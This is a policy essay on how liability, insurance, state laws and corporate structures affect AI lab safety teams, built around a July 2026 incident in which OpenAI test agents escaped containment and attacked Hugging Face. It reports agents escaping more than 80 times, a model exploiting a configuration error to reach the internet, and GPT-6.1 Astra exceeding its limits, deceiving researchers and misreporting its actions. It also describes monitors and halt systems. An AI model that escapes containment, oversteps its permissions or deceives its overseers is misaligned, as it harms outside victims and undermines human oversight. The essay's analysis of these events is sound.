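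In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

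OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards for the tests. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company did so to measure the models' full hacking ability, and that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. There is a good reason for such tests, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to. But removing the model's own restraints makes containment and monitoring more important, and the two employees had worried about monitoring.

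Better monitoring would probably have shortened the attack, which lasted days, though it might not have prevented the first break-in. California also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The employees lost the argument for more monitoring when there was little outside pressure for it. A lawsuit over a model that no customer could use must have seemed unlikely, while the drawbacks of a late release were obvious.

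OpenAI was careful about at least one internal test. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, it reported that it had paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its evaluations had missed. It restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring. But the pause caused little disruption because only a limited group was using the model.

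### A reorganised team and two pauses

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In late July, within weeks of the attack, OpenAI broke up this team, according to the Financial Times. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denied this. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

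According to both accounts, different leaders now handled different risks. Apparently nobody lost a job. Specialists who work closely with other researchers may notice problems earlier, and Microsoft had defended breaking up its ethics team with much the same argument. But separate specialists could overlook a danger that combines two fields, and a single team with its own chief can oppose a launch more visibly.

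On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had slowed the growth of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in some *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company mainly cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities.

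It also changed what happens when the evidence is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that new automated monitors must alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training or test. Doubt is therefore enough to stop a training run, at least for an hour or a day. In 2025, OpenAI's testers thought a ChatGPT update felt "off", but their doubts did not stop it.

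The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI would absorb the 20 percent cost instead of charging customers for it. The figure matches the 20 percent that OpenAI had promised Superalignment, although the two percentages measure different things. Monitoring protects OpenAI from a repeat of the event that had just embarrassed it, while Superalignment wanted to prepare for systems that did not yet exist.

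A second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explains that the company's own monitors had detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. In July, an outside victim had to tell the company that something was wrong.

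### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest win for OpenAI's safety staff came during the second pause, when the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and accurately report what it had done, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive researchers. Jain said that it fell short of the company's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026).

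This fits the definition of a win unusually well, because OpenAI planned a launch, faced a safety objection and decided to withhold the product. The decision hurt its business, but only to a limited extent. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so it still had a new model to sell, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. It may also have had commercial reasons to wait. Customers who use an agent to manage their files do not want one that exceeds its permissions and lies about it, so a product manager could have opposed the launch without caring about catastrophe.

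The earlier release, of GPT-6 Astra, shows how the framework usually works. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, designated Astra as the company's first model with Critical hacking abilities. The designation required stronger safeguards but did not prevent the release, so the rule affected how OpenAI released the model more than whether it did.

### Three dismissals and a resignation

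Within days of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit it. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

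The three disputed this in a public letter on October 8. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press or doing anything wrong in their contact with METR, according to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked.

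OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. It has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair. Even if they were, they could discourage other staff from speaking, because someone who does not know which conversation with an auditor broke the rules may have fewer of them. The letter's writers also feared that OpenAI would use the case to give outside auditors less access.

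Korbak said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Under Facebook's second privacy order, by contrast, only independent directors could remove the officers who ran the privacy program. A safety researcher whose own department can dismiss them has less protection than those officers, even if that department has just stopped a major launch.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at about the same time and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the essay. Robinson praised former colleagues but thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted laboratories to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security,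 working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson had seen the pauses and the cancelled launch and still thought the change was too small.

### The new reviews

OpenAI had begun to adopt part of this approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run. The goal is a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this standard aspirational because each new level of AI ability can bring behavior that nobody predicted.

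OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes reviews at more points. A model and its safeguards must pass one review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before the public can use it. The first review matters because the Hugging Face attack came from unreleased OpenAI models, while earlier safety disputes had mostly concerned launches. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also trains models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

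OpenAI employees can flag incidents for possible public disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. This is better than having each employee guess whether to tell an outsider. But the group consists of OpenAI's leaders, so it is a weak safeguard if they want to keep an incident quiet.

### Why OpenAI became more cautious

Lawsuits cannot directly explain the pauses or the cancelled launch. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that California's suit of November 16 appears to be the first by a state over the attack. The threat of a suit came earlier. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated August 4, state attorneys general demanded all materials about internal concerns, complaints or recommendations for more safeguards in testing. Republican attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve its records,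 according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

If the first pause had ended when OpenAI announced it on August 18, it began no later than August 4, the date of the letter. The letter is therefore unlikely to have caused that pause, though lawyers may have expected an investigation. Legal risk could have had more influence in September, because OpenAI knew by then that states were collecting evidence, and launching a model known to exceed its limits would have given them more.

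The attack is a better explanation. Executives had rejected requests for more monitoring when the danger was hypothetical, and accepted expensive monitoring after the danger became real and public. The effects of publicity and alarm are hard to separate, because the attack embarrassed OpenAI's leaders and also showed them that the employees had been right. Some evidence suggests the alarm was real. Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which was unlikely to reassure customers. The September pause also followed a warning from OpenAI's own monitors.

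The planned share sale could have encouraged caution or discouraged it. Investors might avoid a company whose agents attack strangers, but they also want growth, and the cost of monitoring reduces profit. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI described splitting up the Preparedness team's work as streamlining before the sale. No available evidence shows that the sale caused any particular pause.

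Government pressure could also serve a company's competitive interests. Fortune (2026) reported that in late August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A company might want this because it is worried about the risks, or because it already pays for monitoring and wants its rivals to pay too. Either motive has the same effect for OpenAI's safety team, because a rule that binds every laboratory lowers C, the cost of caution.

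The change may not last. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the August pause a positive sign but argued that a laboratory should wait until it meets a safety standard, not for a fixed number of weeks. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra for failing a standard comes closer to Toner's idea than a two-week pause does.

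### Disasters without plaintiffs

Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. The parents of a teenager who died can sue for damages, and other parents' cases help a company estimate what the next death might cost. A biosecurity researcher who warns about a future pandemic has no such cases to cite. If the company ignores the warning and no pandemic follows, it has saved money, even if the risk was unacceptable.

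If the catastrophe happens, the company may be *judgment-proof*, meaning it cannot pay the full damages. Suppose delaying a model's release would cost a laboratory $300 million and lower the chance of a $2 trillion disaster from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The delay would prevent $400 million of expected harm, more than it costs, so the laboratory should wait under Learned Hand's test. But if the laboratory could pay at most $500 billion, waiting would reduce its expected damages by only $100 million, even if it were certain to be held liable. A company that cared only about liability would therefore release the model without the delay.

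Breaches like the one at Hugging Face are different because they have an identifiable victim and a loss the company could pay. Suppose better monitoring costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million breach from 30 to 5 percent. If records make it easy to prove whose agents caused the breach, so that q is 90 percent, the monitoring saves $22.5 million a year in expected damages, which is more than it costs. The safety team can then get a control approved that also makes a larger disaster less likely, without having to persuade anyone how likely that disaster is.

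A state can also sue before a larger disaster happens. California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices as well as pay penalties. An order to change its practices may matter more than the penalties. California alleges that agents escaped containment more than 80 times, according to Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026), and the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 80 escapes as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, though it could count many more if it found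 that OpenAI had misled each of its users.

OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, and did not reveal every incident it knew of. If the case continues, emails like those of the two employees could help prove that the company knew its monitoring was inadequate. Executives therefore have a reason to act on the next such warning, but lawyers also have a reason to discourage staff from writing it down.

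The new legal threat helps some safety staff much more than others. It supports requests for containment, monitoring and faster shutdowns, because failures in these areas can harm an outside company before they cause a global catastrophe. It does little for a biosecurity team whose warning may prove right only once, or for researchers who want a fifth of the company's chips to study systems that are years away. California's frontier AI law had a similar gap in its incident-reporting rules. It did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. One of its reporting categories covers a developer's loss of control over a model, but only if that loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

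## Which outside conditions strengthen lab safety teams, 2023 to 2026

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI's safety staff a new argument for better monitoring. Laws, regulators, insurers and investors can also help safety staff by getting them information that executives would rather not collect or share, giving someone the right to stop a release, protecting staff from dismissal, or making it riskier to overrule them.

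### Liability for a disaster larger than the laboratory

A laboratory worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of harm can pay at most a tenth of the damages. Suppose it is deciding whether to strictly limit who may use a new model's knowledge of biology. With the limits, there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Without them, the chance is the same but the disaster would cost $5 trillion. The limits therefore prevent $40 billion of expected harm. But even if a court were certain to hold the laboratory liable, it would expect to lose $5 billion either way, because either disaster would bankrupt it. The safety team therefore cannot use liability to justify the limits, even if they cost only $1 million.

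In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan uses a similar example to argue that negligence works better than strict liability for such disasters. Under a negligence rule, the limits might persuade a jury that the laboratory had taken reasonable care. If they lowered q, the chance of being held liable after a disaster, from 90 to 50 percent, the laboratory's expected loss would fall from $4.5 billion to $2.5 billion. The safety team could then justify spending up to $2 billion on the limits, though this is far less than they are worth to everyone else.

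Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a general counsel can tell the company's leaders that matching or exceeding the industry's best practices offers some protection from bankruptcy. Strict liability removes that argument, so lawyers and compliance staff would matter less, and businesspeople and programmers would make more of the decisions. This applies only to disasters too large for the company to pay for. For smaller harms, strict liability may help a safety team more than negligence does, because the company gains less by staying ignorant of a risk.

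No liability rule fully solves the problem. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing a ruinous lawsuit may "gamble for resurrection" by taking bigger risks. A laboratory that expects to lose everything over one model has little more to lose by rushing out the next, and might earn enough from it to survive. Its safety team could therefore be weakest just after a catastrophe. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote that it might be too early to regulate AI development directly, but by 2026 thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and wanted the law to empower independent experts or officials to check laboratories' work before harm occurs.

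### Charging laboratories for near misses

Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, gives liability a larger role. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that lawsuits should do more than fill gaps until regulators act. Weil's summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, starts from the difficulty of proving negligence. A victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law, not building the system doesn't count as one. Weil would therefore apply strict liability to some AI harms, as courts already do for unusually dangerous activities. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

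Weil proposes addressing the judgment-proof problem by charging a laboratory for a catastrophe before it happens. After a smaller, related accident, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the laboratory had risked. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the goal is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

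Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and a 1 percent chance of escaping its testing environment and causing $100 million of harm. The catastrophe adds $500 million to the expected harm, but a laboratory worth $500 billion would expect to pay only $50 million of that, because it can't pay more than it is worth. To charge it for the other $450 million, a court would have to add $45 billion to the damages for an escape.

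| Damages after an escape | Expected saving from cutting the chance of escape from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|
| $100 million, for the harm done | $0.5 million |
| $45.1 billion, including the catastrophe risked | $225.5 million |

With such an award, the saving in expected damages would by itself justify spending up to $225.5 million on containment.

An award like this would face serious legal obstacles. Weil acknowledges that American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. Legislation could change the first rule more easily than a court could. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said the Constitution would permit few punitive awards of ten or more times the damages for the harm done, and the ratio in this example is 450 to 1.

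The proposal could also reward a laboratory for preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The laboratory could then lose the warnings that would have led it to be careful. In reply to a reader with related worries, Weil said the extra damages should apply only where the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A court would need technical experts to establish that, and they may disagree.

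In an article for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil accepts that liability deals poorly with dangers that may give no warning. Liability also can't easily make a laboratory pay for starting a race, even if the laboratory's new model pushes more careful rivals to hurry. A biosecurity team may never see a small version of the pandemic it fears, so it would gain much less from Weil's proposal than a containment team would.

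Liability in general faces two further objections. First, victims must prove causation even under strict liability, and they may be unable to. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with the help of a chatbot, a textbook and a skilled friend, it may be impossible to prove that the chatbot made the difference. Second, liability can make companies too cautious. Ramakrishnan points out that much of a model's benefit goes to people who never pay its developer. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but collected only part of the benefit might let its safety team delay a product that ought to be released, such as a system that helps doctors find rare diseases.

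### Insurance

Weil also wants legislatures to make developers carry more liability insurance the more dangerous their systems' capabilities are. A laboratory could then train or release a powerful model only if an insurer would cover it at a price the laboratory could afford. The requirement would help most where executives underrate a risk. If an insurer charged $400 million to cover a release without extra safeguards and $150 million with them, the safety team could point to an immediate saving of $250 million instead of a lawsuit that might never come.

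No such requirement has become general law, and insurers are moving away from covering AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) found that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November such exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. The exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI, but those companies may ask the developer to cover their losses.

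Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows that insurance might do little to help a lab after a disaster. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company also disclosed that it had made uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses, that insurance for its directors and officers was becoming more expensive, and that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

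A legal duty to buy AI insurance could become a ban if nobody sold it, and any policies that were sold might cover only a small share of the harm. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, proposes four policies to build an insurance market that would speed up the use of AI. An insurer that excludes every AI claim gives a company no reason to be careful, but the market Allen proposes would help safety teams only if insurers inspected labs and charged careful ones less.

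### What negligence law already offers

Laboratories can be sued under existing law. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, found that developers have a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. The duty covers developing, storing and testing a model as well as releasing it, so it can apply to accidents with unreleased models, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

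Courts give a lot of weight to industry practice. If most laboratories test whether their models can help make biological weapons, a jury may treat skipping the test as strong evidence of negligence. A safety team can strengthen its own case by pointing to a rival's precautions, and can help teams elsewhere by publishing its methods. The RAND report recommends that safety-minded developers do this through industry bodies. But if the leading laboratories all drop a precaution, a safety team's case for it is weaker, because an executive can argue that it is no longer normal practice.

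The law is much less settled when somebody else misuses a model. Most American courts hold a company liable for negligently enabling foreseeable harm, but they differ over what counts as foreseeable. Public warnings about misuse make it harder for a laboratory to say it could not have predicted a disaster, although it can point out that no such disaster has happened. The RAND report suggests that this uncertainty could make some developers too cautious and lead others to neglect the risk of being sued. The American Law Institute, whose work often influences judges, is drafting principles on physical harm from AI, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. These could eventually give laboratories' lawyers a clearer answer.

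Lawsuits have already made it riskier to overrule safety staff. Ramakrishnan cites several suits against OpenAI which, like the Raine family's, allege that the company rushed GPT-4o to market despite its safety researchers' objections. One also accuses Microsoft of approving the release through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the tests short. These are allegations, but executives can see from them how a plaintiff could use a rejected request for more time. Ramakrishnan also cites research that found the bad publicity from litigation deters companies more than the money they pay. If so, comparing the damages, D, with the cost of delay understates how much a lawsuit strengthens a safety team's argument.

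### Bills that would limit liability

Some lawmakers want to reduce developers' exposure to lawsuits. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how a legislature could offer developers immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. A company that doesn't have to worry about its own documents being used against it in court has less reason to stop its staff from studying risks. Its safety team might therefore learn more but have less power to act on its findings.

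The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, as long as the developers publish certain information about their models. Developers would still be liable for reckless or deliberate misconduct.

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit AI developers' liability for the largest disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. A developer could qualify by publishing its safety rules and reports, unless it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The exception for recklessness would make an ignored warning especially important, since it might be the only evidence that could make the company lose its protection.

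The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a long ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge the laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but a safety team that cites state law has a weaker argument if its executives expect Congress or a court to block that law soon.

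Experts have been pessimistic about what law can achieve here. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports how 24 American specialists rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures in early 2025. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards as among the least. However, they answered before California passed its frontier AI law and well before the Hugging Face attack, which may have changed what is politically possible.

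### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

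The penalty under SB 53 is tiny next to the cost of delaying a major model. The law may matter more because it turns a company's promise into a legal requirement. A safety team that once could only remind the company of its promise can now ask a lawyer to confirm that the company must keep it. In an early test in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI said it had complied and that the watchdog had misread ambiguous wording. The dispute shows how outsiders can use a published framework to challenge a company, and why the company's lawyers may prefer vague promises.

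SB 53 could also strengthen private lawsuits. According to an article in Lawfare, courts often treat violating a safety law as strong evidence of negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A violation with a $1 million penalty could therefore help victims win a lawsuit worth much more.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's and removed this ban. The ban would have allowed a safety team to argue that a launch was illegal, not just that the company had to document the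 danger.

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign that chapter commit not to go ahead with a model unless they have judged its risks acceptable. They also commit to give their risk staff enough resources and, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate the model.

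The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. A safety team therefore has a strong reason to show executives any risk the company has not properly assessed. But the company first decides what is acceptable, and four months of enforcement is too short to tell whether the Commission will challenge such decisions.

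Rules that bind every laboratory also lower C, the cost of caution. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported in late November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A month earlier, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's prospectus had presented most steps to slow AI development as requiring action by the whole industry. Anthropic's delay shows that one laboratory can exercise some caution without such rules, but its safety team would find a long delay much easier to defend if rivals had to wait too.

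### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had unusual power over OpenAI in 2025 because a nonprofit controlled the company and needed them not to oppose its restructuring plan. In October they accepted the plan on several conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including halting a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the for-profit company's board meetings but does not sit on that board.

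When directors of OpenAI's for-profit company decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They therefore cannot count lost profit as a reason against delaying a release. They could still choose an early release if they believed it served the mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity.

These conditions give OpenAI's safety staff an ally in the committee, which can stop a launch without the chief executive's consent. Few of the risk officers whom banks are legally required to have could do the same. The committee still depends on management for much of its information, and the staff have no right to demand that it act. Published accounts attribute the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI's tests and standards, not to an order from the committee. The committee's power may still have influenced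 executives, who had a reason to cancel the launch themselves before the committee considered doing so.

### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, so an executive who rejects a warning cannot count on keeping it from the board.

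SB 53 does not name outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, so a worried researcher would be safer calling the attorney general than speaking candidly to an evaluator. This gap matters if, as Tomek Korbak says, OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI gives a different reason for the dismissal, and a court might find that no whistleblower law applied to it.

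European law also protects people who report violations of the AI Act, and has done so explicitly since August 2026. Such laws are more useful for exposing concealment than for challenging a bad decision. An employee who reports that a company hid a failed test can get protection more easily than one who disagrees with a chief executive who read the results, followed the company's rules and chose to launch.

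Outside evaluators can give a safety team a second opinion that executives did not write. This can be especially useful when managers suspect their own staff of exaggerating. California requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is willing to host evaluators inside the company even without an agreement among its rivals. Evaluators there could see disputes that a finished report would leave out.

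However, the evaluators may not be fully independent. Ramakrishnan points out that former lab employees founded and staff many of the leading organisations, that some may still own shares in those labs, and that the organisations rely on the labs for access. An evaluator who embarrasses a company may not get to test its next model. Meta's court-approved auditor, by contrast, reports to state attorneys general. A law that guaranteed access would help evaluators publish bad results, but they would still need funding.

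### Selling shares to the public

A laboratory that sells shares takes on a further kind of liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the company's registration statement contains a false statement or misleading omission about something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the officers who sign the document can also be liable unless they show that they investigated it reasonably. This gives them a personal reason to ask the head of safety whether the company does the tests it describes.

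The sums at stake in shareholder suits can be much larger than the harm to an accident's direct victims. Suppose a laboratory worth $500 billion hides that its agents keep escaping, and its shares fall by 10 percent when the news comes out. Its shareholders lose $50 billion, even if the escapes caused only $100 million of damage. Only some of them could sue successfully, but even a tenth of their loss would be $5 billion, or 50 times the damage.

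Anthropic's filings may be an example of this pressure. One threshold in its safety policy concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said in its first amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the second, filed on November 10, that it had. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A technical report dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner explains that both can be true because the report concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's overall progress. The filing made a safety judgment important to investors, but it doesn't show whether securities law changed that judgment or only how Anthropic described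 it.

Disclosure rules give companies more reason to admit risks than to reduce them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who buys shares after reading that would struggle to complain later that the company hid the danger. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still plays down in the prospectus both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it sounds more like an ordinary company.

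A stock listing also gives employees legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected securities fraud, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that these employees do not have to prove that their employer intended to retaliate. Safety researchers at a listed laboratory would therefore have a federal claim if it punished them for reporting that they believed it had lied to investors about its testing, but not if it punished them for saying that a fully disclosed risk was too high.

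Investors can also put pressure on safety staff by demanding growth. Anthropic has tried to limit this pressure through its legal structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. This structure makes it easier for directors to defend a costly delay, but does not oblige them to order one.

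The seven founders will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and employees will have special shares with votes on a few. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A safety team at Anthropic therefore still depends heavily on the founders' convictions, although its members could vote with other employees on those few matters.

### Internal audit

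Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI laboratories should have internal auditors, as banks and most other listed companies do. In the arrangement Schuett describes, the people who build and sell the product manage its risks from day to day, while separate risk staff assist and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups and report directly to the board. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that an AI model is safe enough, while the head of internal audit might report that the method behind that conclusion is flawed.

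The auditors could ask why a laboratory chose not to test for a particular danger, or whether its engineers played down an alarming result. They could also attend meetings and read documents to check whether staff followed the company's safety framework in practice or only on paper. Before the Hugging Face attack, they could have told OpenAI's board that executives had turned down two employees' requests for better monitoring. Schuett adds that auditors could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers because they don't answer to management.

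Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction, that executives can capture the auditors, and that the auditors may lack the skill to spot a bad practice. Experience elsewhere supports these doubts. Internal auditors have been pressured to soften their findings, and TD Bank's internal auditors did not prevent its failures. An auditor also needs access to secret technical information to judge a frontier model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how laboratories could balance that access against security, and suggests that internal audits could help them meet their duties under the European code.

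In the table, which compares the conditions, "the team" means a laboratory's safety staff.

| Condition | Information | Right to stop a release | Protection from dismissal | Cost of overruling the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | Lawsuits expose ignored warnings, but fear of them discourages research | Only if a court orders it | None | Higher, up to what the laboratory can pay |
| Punitive damages for near misses (proposed) | Could discourage staff from recording small accidents | None | None | Much higher for dangers that give warning |
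| Compulsory insurance (proposed) | Insurers would ask for test results | An insurer could refuse cover | None | Higher premiums straight away |
| Limits on developers' liability (proposed) | More, if disclosure is a condition | None | None | Lower, except after reckless conduct |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports on internal use | None | For reports of catastrophic danger to certain recipients | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
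| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports within 72 hours | None; Hochul's changes removed a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Little | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk assessments and outside evaluation | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | For reports of violations | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
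| Attorneys general's conditions (OpenAI only) | The safety committee's chair observes board meetings | The committee can halt a release | None | Higher, because directors may not put profit before safety |
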